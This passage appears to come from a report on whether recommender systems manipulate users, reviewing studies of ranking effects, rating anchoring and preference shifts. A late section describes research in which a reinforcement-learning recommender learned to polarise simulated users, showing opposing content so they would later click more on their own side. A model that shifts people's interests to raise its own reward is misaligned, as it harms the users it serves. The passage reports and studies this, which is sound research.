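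Suppose engineers design a recommender to increase viewing time, and it starts showing diet videos to anxious girls, which they didn't intend. If they find out and leave the system running, they are at least knowingly accepting that result.

The system might also have an intent of its own, in a technical sense that does not imply consciousness. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as planning how that behaviour will affect its objective. One definition they discuss requires that the system took the action, had alternatives, and rated none of them higher. The app meets this definition, since it compared 1.6 with 1.2. Another definition also requires that the system can observe the result and foresees it. The app can observe viewing time but has no measure of distress, so under this definition it intends the viewing but not any distress that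 comes with it.

A further test is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Engineers could alter the training data so that diet videos no longer held the teenager's attention on anxious evenings. If the retrained app stopped showing the videos, it had shown them before because they added viewing time. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes a looser standard, which the diet videos easily meet: influence need only be non-accidental, meaning that what the system optimises for explains it.

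Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that manipulation is the wrong concept for much algorithmic selection, because standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, and such selection involves neither. This is convincing for accounts on which somebody must be trying to mislead, but less so for accounts on which indifference is enough, because a company can show indifference by measuring only the minutes people spend on its service.

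### Four cases

Suppose someone searches a shopping site for waterproof walking boots. The site might list a well-matched pair at the top. It might instead put a pair there because the manufacturer paid for the position, without disclosing the payment. Or the page for the boots might show "only one left" when the warehouse holds 400 pairs. The table applies the four definitions to these cases and to the diet videos. The verdicts follow from the definitions but are not the philosophers' own.

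| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty mental states (Noggle) | Too little reflection (Sunstein, 2015) | Indifference (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant search result | No | No | No | Only if the site didn't care whether its ranking showed shoppers what suited them |
| Undisclosed paid placement | Yes, if it exploits shoppers' trust in the top result | Yes, if the site wants shoppers to think the boots earned their place | To some degree | Yes |
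| Diet videos for an anxious teenager | Only if somebody intended it | Only if somebody intended it | Yes, to a high degree | Yes |
| False "only one left" label | Yes, unless the shopper sees through it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The accounts agree most about the false label. If a shopper sees through the trick, Susser and colleagues would call it a failed attempt at manipulation, while under the other accounts it is still manipulation. A true label is harder to classify. It gives the shopper a real reason to hurry, but the site may display it because people in a hurry think less.

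The relevant search result is a good test of Klenk's account. Suppose the site would have used any order that sold as many boots, and the order it chose happened to suit the shopper perfectly. The ranking is still manipulative under Klenk's definition. Readers have a reason to reject the definition if they find that conclusion absurd, or to keep it if they think the shopper was merely lucky.

The accounts disagree most about the diet videos, which are also the closest of the four cases to what a feed that ranks by engagement ordinarily does. The influence is hidden and exploits a vulnerability, and the girl's attention is going to the wrong things, but no person meant this to happen. On Noggle's account, the case is therefore not manipulation, because, as Werner (2024) explains in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, that account defines manipulation by what the influencer intentionally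 does.

In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents that described detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said that it had never used this information to target advertisements at them. If a company did deliberately use such information to sell diet products to teenagers, the practice would be manipulative on all four accounts.

### Are recommenders generally manipulative?

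European private law has long had to distinguish ordinary sales talk from unfair influence, and its principles support a defence of recommenders. Every recommendation is an attempt to influence, but somebody has to select and order the items, and people know that a shopping site wants to sell them things. Suggesting similar products helps shoppers compare, and most advertisements are easy to ignore. Even a "bestseller" label, if accurate, is some evidence of quality.

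On this view, recommenders are influential but not generally manipulative. They become manipulative when undisclosed criteria that users would not expect mostly determine the ranking, as with the paid placement. They also do so when they detect and exploit a user's low mood or play on a fear, for instance by advertising loans to someone in debt who is trying to read the news. Disclosure can fix the problem with the paid placement but may do little in the other cases, since learning that a site is showing her mascara because she feels insecure does not make a user less insecure.

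The defence works well for shopping sites, where people arrive with an aim, but is weaker for feeds. Private law mainly concerns contracts, and choosing the next video doesn't commit the user to anything, so the two hours that Nora lost to her video app fall outside it. Users may also know less than the defence assumes. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, more than half of Facebook users said they did not understand why particular posts appeared in their feeds.

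A recommender has to show items in some order, but that does little to defend a particular order against the charge of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man on a crowded underground train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers, and who uses the crush to knock a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that he had to bump into people doesn't excuse knocking his rival off the train.

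Klenk (2020), in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, argues that newsfeed algorithms manipulate people in their normal operation because they do not aim to reveal users' reasons. This conclusion is broad because Klenk's definition of manipulation is broad. It also depends on the system's purpose, so it might not apply to a feed built to find what people would have good reason to watch.

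The legal scholar Karen Yeung makes a different argument, based on the idea of a "hypernudge". A cafeteria has one fixed layout for everybody, but a digital platform can use data about each person to rearrange their options, and adjust them again after every response. Yeung calls such nudges "nimble, unobtrusive and highly potent" (quoted in Susser and Grimaldi, 2021, *Measuring Automated Influence*). Susser and colleagues add that people stop noticing an interface they use every day, which makes its influence harder to see.

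A personalised feed can fairly be called "nimble" and "unobtrusive", but calling it "highly potent" requires evidence, and Susser and Grimaldi found mixed results in the research on advertising. In one prominent experiment, advertisements matched to people's psychological traits were nearly 50% more effective than generic ones, yet fewer than 1% of the people who saw them bought anything. Other studies found that targeting backfired when it felt intrusive. Adapting to each person also doesn't make an influence manipulative by itself. Software that picks a pupil's next maths exercise adapts to the pupil, who may be glad of it. The hypernudge argument therefore shows that platforms are unusually well equipped to manipulate people, but not that they generally do so.

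### Telling manipulation from influence

Whether an influence is wrong depends on how it works and whose interests it serves, so measuring the size of its effect does not settle the question. Susser and Grimaldi point out that a highly effective influence may be acceptable and an ineffective one may still do harm. For example, a "bridge out" sign turns back almost every driver without manipulating them, while a false "only one left" label would be a trick even if it swayed only one shopper in 200.

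Effect sizes measure how much is at stake. In a hypothetical case where targeting raised the share of viewers who buy from 0.6% to 0.9%, an advertisement shown to a million people would gain 3,000 buyers. If an influence has no effect, nobody has been manipulated, though there may have been an attempt. Klenk and Hancock (2019) warn in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that showing a technology is manipulative does not show that its users have lost autonomy, which needs testing separately.

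To show that a recommendation manipulated people and did not merely change what they did, researchers need evidence about why it worked. One way to get this evidence is to vary what people are told. Suppose 5% of shoppers buy a pair of boots when it appears fifth in a list, 12% when it appears first without a label, and 7% when it appears first with a label saying that the manufacturer paid for the position. Moving the boots to the top raised the purchase rate by seven percentage points, and disclosing the payment removed five of those points. Most of the effect therefore depended on shoppers not knowing about the payment. Some shoppers may have avoided the labeled boots because they dislike advertising, so the researchers should also ask what shoppers thought the top position meant.

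Zaire's case shows that an influence can be manipulative even if it persists after it is disclosed. In such a case, the evidence has to concern vulnerability. Researchers could take teenagers with the same existing interest in dieting and check whether the app shows them more diet videos on evenings when they are anxious. If it does, and they watch for longer on those evenings, the app is exploiting a weakness as well as matching a taste, whether or not anyone planned it.

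People's own judgements are also evidence of whether a recommender has manipulated them. Susser and Grimaldi suggest telling people how a system targeted them and then asking whether they feel used. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users in advance how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and asking later whether they approve of how they have changed. These answers are not conclusive, because an influence that changes what people want may also change what they approve of.

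Evidence of intent or indifference is mostly inside the company. The most useful records would show that staff launched a version of the feed that increased viewing, even though they knew from a test that another version left users better informed about what they were choosing. Such records would be good evidence of indifference, but outsiders can rarely see them or run the retraining test themselves. The code that Twitter published in 2023 left out the trained models, which Carroll and colleagues consider the most important part for an audit of manipulation. They also note that a company would probably suffer if it published a finding that its own system was manipulative.

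## How much does ranking change what people choose?

An item's place in a list can affect whether people notice or choose it, whatever the item is like. Economists call this the position effect. Platforms put the items they expect people to like at the top, so the simplest way to measure the effect is to shuffle the list.

### Hotels in random order

In 2012 and 2013, the travel site Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order. It later released a dataset of hotel searches for a data-mining competition, and about a third of those searches were randomized. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) used the randomized searches to separate the effect of a hotel's position from the effect of its quality.

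In the random lists, a hotel in the first five places was 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than a comparable hotel in 21st place or lower. The advantage was 2.7 points for places six to ten and 0.8 points for places 16 to 20. But once someone had opened a hotel's page, its place in the list made no measurable difference to whether they booked it, and about 7% of clicks led to a booking.

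Ranking can still affect purchases by changing how many people look at an item. In an invented example, 100 people open a hotel's page when it is at the top of the results, and 30 open it when it is far down. If 7% of them book in each case, the hotel gets seven bookings at the top and about two lower down. The top position more than triples bookings without making people who open the page any more likely to book.

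Under Expedia's own ranking, a larger share of clicks on hotels near the top also led to bookings. The random lists suggest that this happened because Expedia had put more appealing hotels there. Without those lists, the booking records could be mistaken for evidence that a high position persuades people to buy.

The top place could still have a small persuasive effect despite equal booking rates, because people who scroll a long way down and open a hotel may be keener on it than people who open the first one they see. The dataset also leaves out every search in which the customer clicked on nothing, so it shows little about people who glanced at the list and left.

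The journal version of *The Power of Rankings* (2018) estimates an average position effect of $1.92, meaning that looking one place further down the list puts customers off as much as an extra $1.92 on the bill would. The estimate comes from a model in which a hotel becomes less appealing as its price rises, and looking at it takes more effort the further down the list it is. The average room in the data cost about $160 a night. Earlier studies of hotel searches, which had no randomly ordered lists, had produced estimates as high as $35. But the figure is sensitive to the model and the destination. Ursu's dissertation, an earlier version of the work, had an average of $2.64, with estimates for its four destinations ranging from $0.84 to $5.09.

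The effect of ranking varies widely around these averages from hotel to hotel. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2021) uses the same random lists to estimate how much each kind of hotel gains by moving up. For an average hotel, moving from the middle of a list of 26 to the top raises the chance of a click by 1.8 percentage points, about 40% of the average click rate, and the chance of a booking by 0.1 points, about 38% of the average booking rate. The two proportions are nearly equal, as we would expect if position works by getting people to look at a hotel.

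Cheaper hotels gain more from moving up the ranking. With other features held equal, moving up one place adds 0.19 percentage points to the click rate of a hotel at the 10th percentile of price, but less than 0.07 points at the 90th. The gain in booking rate falls proportionally more, from 0.013 points to about 0.0025. Hotels with other features customers like, such as more stars or better reviews, also tend to gain more. This is partly because Greminger measures absolute gains, and a hotel that few people want at any position has few clicks to gain.

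The pattern limits what a platform can gain by pushing expensive rooms, because each booking brings in more commission but there are fewer bookings. Greminger simulated three rankings, designed to maximise revenue, the number of bookings and the benefit to customers respectively. All three did better than both a random order and Expedia's own ranking on all three measures. Earlier analyses of the same data, including Ursu's, had found sharper conflicts between these aims. They assumed that customers see the whole list at once, whereas in Greminger's model customers discover hotels by scrolling, which is closer to what people do. But the model counts only revenue that rises with the price of the room. It leaves out payments from hotels for a better position, where the platform's interests and the customer's are most likely to diverge.

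### Effort or trust

People may start at the top of a ranked list because looking further takes effort, or because they expect the best items to be there. Both reasons would produce the same clicks. Shuffling the list without telling people does not separate the two explanations, because they may still trust the order even though it is now random.

Ursu partly tested whether effort explains the effect of position. Expedia sometimes put an advertisement for an unnamed, discounted hotel in fifth place, which pushed the fifth-ranked hotel down to sixth place on the page. That hotel's chance of a click fell by about two percentage points. Ursu attributed the fall to effort because Expedia still ranked the hotel fifth. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the estimate was only just distinguishable from chance and some customers may have clicked on the advertisement instead, which the data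 do not record.

Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024), in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, separated the effects of effort and trust in an online experiment. In each of ten rounds, 961 participants chose one product from a list of ten. Each product had a visible score and a hidden score, and the participant earned the sum of the two. Clicking on a product revealed its hidden score but deducted one point. One group saw the products in random order and knew it. A second group also saw a random order but wasn't told. For a third group, products with high hidden scores tended to be near the top, and participants had to find this out themselves.

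Participants who knew the order was random had no reason to trust it, but they still favoured products near the top. Moving a product down one place reduced its chance of a click by as much as taking 0.3 points off its visible score. Fong and colleagues attribute this to effort, in which they include the habit of reading from the top down. In the group with the informative order, moving down one place had the same effect as losing 0.55 points, and the effect grew as people learned that the top products were better. For that group, effort explained 35% of the difference in clicks between first and tenth place, and trust explained the other 65%.

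The second experiment tested what happens when a platform abuses that trust. Over 3,500 people played 15 rounds with 20 products. In some groups, the ranking was helpful at first, but then the two products with the worst hidden scores took the top two places without warning. Participants needed several rounds to adjust. A model that attributes the whole position effect to effort predicts that such a change would reduce the value shoppers get from their purchases by 3.3%, compared with 0.84% in a model that allows them to learn.

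Whether people choose top-ranked items out of trust or to save effort matters for autonomy because the two call for different remedies. A shopper who starts at the top because the order has served her well has a reason to do so. That reason becomes a bad one if the site starts selling the top places, but she can stop trusting the order once she knows. Information helps less when people are saving effort. Learning that an order is random or paid for does not make the thirtieth hotel easier to reach, though a filter or a different order would.

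The experiment probably makes learning whether to trust a ranking look easier than it is. Participants saw a hidden score seconds after clicking and then played again. Someone who books two hotels a year and never stays in the ones she passed over gets very little feedback on whether the ranking was good.

The balance between the two explanations probably varies by setting. *The Effects of Ads on Beliefs and Implications for Consumer Search* describes an experiment in a simulated online shop. Display ads changed what people believed about a product's price and quality, and those beliefs affected purchases, but most of the ads' effect came from making the product visible.

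### What Netflix's recommendations add

Netflix titles have no individual prices and each subscriber sees a different page, so one way to measure the effect of ranking is to estimate how much people would watch if the page were different. The model by Zielnicki and colleagues predicted that simpler recommenders would reduce engagement, meaning the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day, by between 4% and 16%. These figures may be underestimates because the simulation keeps subscribers' trust in the page at its current level.

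Netflix reports that about 80% of viewing hours start from its recommendations. This is much larger than the figures above, but it measures where people were when they pressed play, not how much the recommendations changed what they watched. If the recommendations had been worse, many people would still have found something to watch, or would have searched for the title they had in mind.

In the same model, exposure accounted for only 6.8% of the gap in viewing between people who got a recommendation for a title and average subscribers who did not. An example shows how so small a share fits with the finding that a recommendation triples an average user's chance of watching. Suppose that this chance is one in 1,000 without a recommendation. The study's percentages then imply roughly the following chances per 1,000:

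| | Without the recommendation | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average subscriber | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Subscriber to whom Netflix recommends the title | 16 | 30 | 14 |

The gap runs from 1 to 30. Of those 29 points, 15 are there before any recommendation, because Netflix picked people who already liked that sort of title. A recommendation would add two points for anybody, which is the exposure effect. It adds about 12 more for the people Netflix picked, which is the targeting effect. Exposure and targeting together make up nearly half of the gap, so the 6.8%, which covers exposure alone, understates how much recommendations matter. In the example, a little over half of the viewings by people who received the recommendation would have happened without it.

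The decomposition depends on the model's assumption that recommending a given title in a given part of the page adds the same amount to its appeal for every subscriber. In the model, some people respond more than others only because of their existing tastes and the other titles available to them. It does not account for people who are unusually suggestible, or who give in after seeing the same title every night for a week. It also cannot distinguish a recommendation that told someone about a good film from one that wore her down, and the researchers avoid precise claims about how much users benefit.

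A recommender also affects which titles attract an audience. In the model, switching to a list of popular titles would raise a standard index of viewing concentration by 42.5%, and going back to the type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier would raise it by 37.5%. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested a smaller change on about 8.5 million subscribers. For 60 days in 2025, one group kept the algorithm as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix introduced.

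The improvements moved Netflix's recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles towards moderately popular ones, and made little difference to how often it recommended the least popular half. The concentration of recommendations fell by 5.7%, but the concentration of viewing fell by only 1.2%. Viewing time rose by 0.37%.

Subscribers who received the improvements finished more titles and gave more of them a thumbs up, but the share of watched titles that they rated positively fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to start additional titles that they liked a little less than their usual choices. All six researchers were Netflix employees. Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups sound, but outsiders can't tell which other outcomes Netflix measured. Sixty days of viewing data also can't show whether anyone's tastes changed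 permanently.

### When earlier choices set the order

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes MusicLab, an experiment on how songs' popularity changes when people can see what others chose. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw no information about other people's choices. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads, so differences between them had to come from early accidents and from how later visitors reacted.

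One version of the experiment showed the download counts beside songs in random order. Another listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. In both versions, hits were bigger and harder to predict than among visitors who saw no counts, and the effect was stronger with the ordered column. "Lockdown" by 52metro came 26th among visitors who saw no counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still had some influence, as the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

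The ordered column changed the songs' positions and also made the counts more conspicuous, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of position. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Coco Krumme and colleagues (2012) reanalyzed the data and split each choice into two steps, trying a song and then deciding whether to download it. Popularity and placement affected which songs people tried, but made little difference to whether they downloaded a song once they had listened to it. Ursu found the same pattern for hotels.

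In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity chart, so that new visitors saw the least downloaded songs as the most popular. Many of the songs falsely shown as popular then became somewhat more popular. The very best songs recovered over time, but visitors who saw the reversed chart downloaded fewer songs overall.

A listener in the world where "Lockdown" came first may have had good reasons of her own for downloading it. Her choice can be autonomous on most accounts even though the chart determined which songs she tried. But the chart is poor evidence that listeners wanted "Lockdown" more than the songs below it, because it helped produce the downloads it counted. A platform that defends its ranking by citing users' clicks has the same problem.

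Newer evidence comes from Reddit's "popular" page, which shows posts that are attracting attention across the site. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) gave 585 Reddit users screenshots of this page with ten posts each, and asked them to pick one to three posts they would like to read. Different participants saw the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that people picked it by about 40%. If a quarter of participants would pick a post at the top, about one in six would pick it lower down.

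Participants rarely mentioned position when they explained their choices. Here too, rank changed which posts people paid attention to, but not how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought the posts were. Unlike showing download counts in MusicLab, showing the numbers of votes and comments made no significant difference. This may be because every post on the page was already popular, so the numbers did little to distinguish them. Participants chose from still images with a two-minute limit, and people may choose differently when scrolling on a phone.

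Some definitions of manipulation require the influence to be hidden, and the Reddit result is relevant to whether ranking meets that condition. People who don't mention position may be unaware of its effect on them, or may think it too obvious to bring up. Either way, users' own accounts of what influenced them will tend to understate the effect of rank.

### Search results and votes

Attention matters more when the items in the list argue for something. *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with more than 4,500 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read brief descriptions of the candidates, said whom they preferred, and then researched the election for up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine. Everyone could reach the same web pages, but one group saw pages favouring one candidate first, another saw pages favouring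 the opponent first, and a control group saw a mixed order.

Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. This percentage is the growth in the number of people supporting the favoured candidate, so a rise from 50 supporters to 60 in a group of 100 counts as 20%, although only ten people in 100 changed their preference. Many participants did not notice the bias, and even fewer noticed it when the researchers put a result favouring the other candidate third or fourth.

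The effect has held up in a replication by largely the same team. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and two co-authors measured a shift of 39%, close to the 37% in the original online experiment. A simple alert that the results were biased reduced the shift to 22%, and a more detailed alert reduced it to 14%. People who saw the alerts spent more time on lower results. Only alternating between results for the two candidates eliminated the effect.

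Tim Draws and colleagues (2021) got a different result in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They gave people with mild opinions on debated topics a balanced set of search results and varied how strongly the top of the list leaned to one side. The order did not affect how far opinions moved. Exploratory analysis suggested that people shifted towards whichever view was more common among the results they examined. Both sets of findings can be true if order matters mainly because it determines what people read. Order would then matter less in a short balanced list, where people can read both sides, than in a slanted ranking where they read only a one-sided first page.

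The larger dispute is about what the experiments imply for real elections. The American participants in the original study chose between candidates for prime minister of Australia, whom most of them knew nothing about, and stated their preference right after searching. Voters in their own country have party loyalties, hear about candidates from friends and the news, and have weeks to forget what they read in a search. The Indian experiment used real voters during a real campaign, but they too searched once and answered immediately.

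Epstein later estimated that Google's results had moved at least 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. He combined an effect measured in the laboratory with search results collected from fewer than 100 people, and assumed that the effect carries over to a contest in which nearly everyone already knew both candidates. The experiments are good evidence that ranking can sway people who know and care little about the choice, but not that Google slanted its results or changed an outcome.

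Real searches are harder to interpret because people's preferences also affect what they click. In a later study, published in *Nature* in 2023, Robertson and his colleagues recorded what Google showed volunteers and what they then clicked. The volunteers chose more partisan news than Google had shown them, so they were not simply taking the top results.

### Amazon's own products

Amazon sells its own brands in the shop where it ranks products, so it can gain by ranking them above competing products. Economists call this self-preferencing. The news organisation The Markup looked for it in 2021 by collecting the results of nearly 3,500 popular searches. Amazon's own brands and products exclusive to the site made up 5.8% of the products in the sample but came first 19.5% of the time, often ahead of competitors with better ratings. Amazon denied favouring its brands in search results.

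Amazon's own products may rank high because they are cheap, popular or quick to arrive, so a high position doesn't prove favouritism. *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay, 2023) used a browser extension to record what a panel of shoppers saw. Amazon's brands ranked higher than other products with similar prices, ratings and delivery times. Their advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one sponsored products receive. The researchers could compare only features that shoppers can see, so Amazon might have had another reason for the ranking, such as a low rate of returns. Even so, a shopper who takes the ranking for neutral advice is in much the same position as one who doesn't know that a placement is paid for.

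The harm to shoppers depends on what they would have bought otherwise. The same three economists tested this in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025) by using an extension to hide Amazon's brands from randomly chosen participants. Those participants mostly bought similar products from other sellers, and they neither searched for longer nor moved to other shops. Amazon's self-preferencing may therefore change little for someone buying batteries except the brand, but the rival manufacturer whose batteries she never saw has lost a sale.

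## Do recommendations change what people like?

Reordering hotels, songs or posts changes which ones people pick, mostly because it changes which ones they look at. Their tastes can stay the same. Suppose Tom has never cared for jazz, and his music app starts recommending it. He might play a jazz album because it is at the top of the screen and he doesn't feel like looking further. He might rate the album higher than he otherwise would, because the app showed a prediction that he would like it. Or he might come to love jazz over a few months, and look for it even when the app recommends something else.

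A preference shift is a change in what a person likes or wants that results from what a system showed them. A listener who falls in love with jazz because an app recommended it has had a preference shift. A listener who plays a recommended jazz album may be making a new choice based on old tastes, and one who rates it too generously is reporting those tastes inaccurately. The app's log may look much the same in each case. Researchers have good experimental evidence that recommendations change choices and reports. The evidence that they change tastes is much thinner, and some of the best-known results come from simulated users.

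### Ratings that follow the prediction

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to a number they have just seen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this by spinning a wheel of fortune and then asking people how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. The number on the wheel influenced people's answers, even though they knew it was random.

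Recommenders often display a predicted rating beside an item before the user rates it. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Cosley et al., 2003) tested whether this number pulls the user's own rating toward it. Users re-rated films they had rated before. Their ratings were highly consistent when they saw no prediction, but shifted toward a false prediction set one point above or below their original rating. The researchers also found that users could detect systems that manipulated predictions. But these users were trying to remember how much they had liked a film, and the false number may only have filled a gap in their memory.

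Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, ran a study that did not rely on participants' memory. They showed 206 people an episode of a situation comedy that none of them had seen, and asked them to rate it from one to five stars straight afterwards. Before rating it, most participants read that a recommender system predicted they would give it either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, a number the researchers had assigned at random. The table shows the average rating in each group.

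| When participants saw the prediction, and how the researchers described the system | Prediction of 1.5 | Prediction of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before watching, ordinary system | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After watching, ordinary system | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before watching, system "in its early stages of development" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

A control group that saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 stars on average.

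If the prediction had changed how much people enjoyed the episode, it should have influenced those who read it before watching more than those who read it afterward. The timing made no measurable difference. Adomavicius and colleagues concluded that the prediction probably takes effect while people are working out their answer, which would mean it changes what they report. However, each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect on enjoyment.

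People had less reason to trust the unfinished system's predictions, and the influence of those predictions was too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that people were not just echoing whatever number they saw. Someone hesitating between three stars and four for a programme they have just watched could reasonably give some weight to a prediction that is meant to reflect their taste.

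In a second experiment, with 197 other people, a working recommender predicted how each person would rate an unfamiliar show. The researchers showed people either the real prediction or one raised or lowered by 1.5 stars. Relative to the system's real predictions, ratings were about half a star higher among people who saw a raised prediction than among those who saw a lowered one. Showing the unaltered prediction had no effect on average. Across the two experiments, each extra star shown raised people's ratings by about a fifth of a star. The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), reports that the effect grows in proportion to the size of the alteration.

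Those ratings then go back into the system. If Tom would have given an album three stars but sees a predicted rating of four, he may give it 3.2. The system then records an error of 0.8 stars instead of one, so it appears more accurate than it is, and its estimate of Tom's taste shifts towards the mistaken prediction. He may then receive more albums of a kind he only moderately likes.

Predictions also influence what people are willing to pay. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018) describes three experiments with digital songs. Random ratings changed the prices people named, and so did real recommendations with errors added by the researchers. According to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School, each extra star raised the price by 10–15%. The effect persisted when people had to listen to a sample of the song right before naming a price, so not knowing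 what a song sounds like cannot fully explain it. A shop that knowingly inflated its predictions would be manipulating customers on Noggle's account, because it would be trying to give them a false belief about their own tastes.

### What people expect of films they have not seen

A recommendation can also inform people. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Economics of Recommender Systems* using MovieLens, a non-commercial website where people rate films and receive suggestions for others. For each of 1,006 users, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with similar predictions. One film in each group, chosen at random, could appear among the site's recommendations and in a survey. Another could appear only in the survey, and the third in neither. Asking about a film reminds people that it exists, so the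 researchers used the survey-only films to separate the effect of that reminder from the effect of the recommendation.

Over about six months in 2021, users watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the survey-only films and 3.2% of the recommended films, by the stricter of the study's two measures of watching. Recommending a film therefore increased viewing far more than bringing it to mind with a survey did.

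In the survey, users reported how many stars they expected to give each unseen film and how sure they were. On average, a recommendation did not move these expectations towards the site's prediction. Expectations moved only when users had been unsure, and even for the most unsure they moved by an estimated 0.05 stars or so. The true effect may be larger, because users tended to watch the films that a recommendation had made most attractive, and those films were then left out of the next survey. Recommendations also led users to find out more for themselves, raising the share of films whose details page they visited from 1.2% to 5.7%.

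Expecting to enjoy a film is different from having a taste for films of that kind. Someone who has always loved slow Japanese dramas may expect little of a particular one until the site recommends it, but the recommendation doesn't change her taste. Aridor and colleagues also found that watching a film made people more certain about similar films, though a recommendation alone did not. One successful recommendation could therefore change someone's choices for years without changing their tastes. Tom might play a recommended jazz album, discover that it suits him, and choose jazz more confidently from then on because he has learned something about a taste he already had.

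An experiment testing for a change in taste would have to continue after the recommendations stopped. A music service could recommend jazz to a random half of its users for three months, then show everyone the same mixed page and compare how much jazz each half played a year later. Some of the difference would still come from knowledge, because the first half would have heard of more jazz musicians. Asking both halves to rate unfamiliar jazz pieces, without showing them predicted ratings, would come closer to measuring taste.

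### Why it can pay to change tastes

Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more material for them or because people who have them click more. A system designed to maximize clicks over a long period can therefore get more of them by moving people towards those tastes.

Suppose a system has ten rounds with one user and has to choose a topic to recommend. Her click rate for topic A stays at 50%, so ten rounds of A yield 5 clicks on average. She clicks on topic B only 30% of the time for the first three rounds, but then she comes to like it and clicks 80% of the time. Ten rounds of B therefore yield an average of 3 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.5 clicks. A system that maximizes clicks in the next round picks A, because 0.5 is greater than 0.3, while one that maximizes clicks over all ten rounds picks B.

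The two topics break even at five rounds, so B does better over any longer period. Many systems also count later clicks for less than earlier ones. Over ten rounds, B still does better if each click counts 80% as much as a click one round earlier, but A does better at 70%. The system can learn to favour B just from records in which people who saw B several times started clicking on it more, without anyone telling it anything about tastes.

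The usual way to train a system to plan ahead is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries sequences of actions and learns which bring the most total reward. YouTube and Meta have both published work on using it for recommendations.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses the term "user tampering" for changing a user's interests to earn more reward later. A system can learn user tampering if its recommendations affect a user's interests in a way that raises its later reward. It exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on interests. In that case, the user in the example would go on clicking on B 30% of the time, and the system would choose A. The system actually chooses B, so it exploits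 user tampering. The definition does not require the change in her interests to be bad for her.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that engineers can't easily design this possibility away, because a user's interests affect her clicks even though the system never observes them. Different interests can produce the same record, as with Brown's viewer who stops on a video for twelve seconds. A system that learns from clicks is therefore always responding to interests it cannot observe, and may also be changing them.

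Researchers trained a recommender system on five simulated users, from "strong left" to "strong right", to find out whether it would exploit user tampering. The system made 30 recommendations to a user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The researchers wrote the simulation so that seeing content from the opposing side made users more likely to click on content from their own side. This rule simplifies findings about social media users.

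With a left-wing user, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying her preferences. In the second quarter it mainly showed her right-wing posts, which she rarely clicked on but which made her more left-wing. In the second half it showed her left-wing posts, which she now clicked on more often than she would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user centrist posts, because it had no way to change that user's interests. The system used the same strategy with simulated users that were not in its training.

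The result shows that a standard learning method can find and exploit a weakness of this kind without being told to. It is not evidence that real people have the weakness, because the researchers built it into the simulated users. The system's strategy also brought little benefit, since a crude alternative that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck to the source with the best results got about as many clicks. Yet when the researchers repeated the training, the system repeatedly learned the polarising strategy. A company could therefore end up with such a system even if changing its users did almost nothing for its profits.

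### Twenty years of book ratings

The social theorist Shoshana Zuboff argues that companies which profit from predicting behaviour will eventually try to shape it, because that is the surest way to make their predictions come true. If she is right, their recommenders should have made it harder over time for people to change their preferences. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) looked for such a trend in Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018.

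The study uses a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, from Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*. It is meant to capture how much effort a user has to make before a system recognises that their preference has changed. For a category such as thrillers, the calculation has four steps:

1. For each period, multiply the user's rating of each book by how closely the book fits the category, and add up the results. This gives the user's score for thrillers.
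2. Work out the user's normal range, which is the average of recent scores plus or minus two standard deviations (a measure of how much the scores vary).
3. Find a stretch in which the score starts above the normal range and ends below it. The measure treats this as a change of preference.
4. Add up the scores inside the normal range during that stretch. The total is the Barrier-to-Exit.

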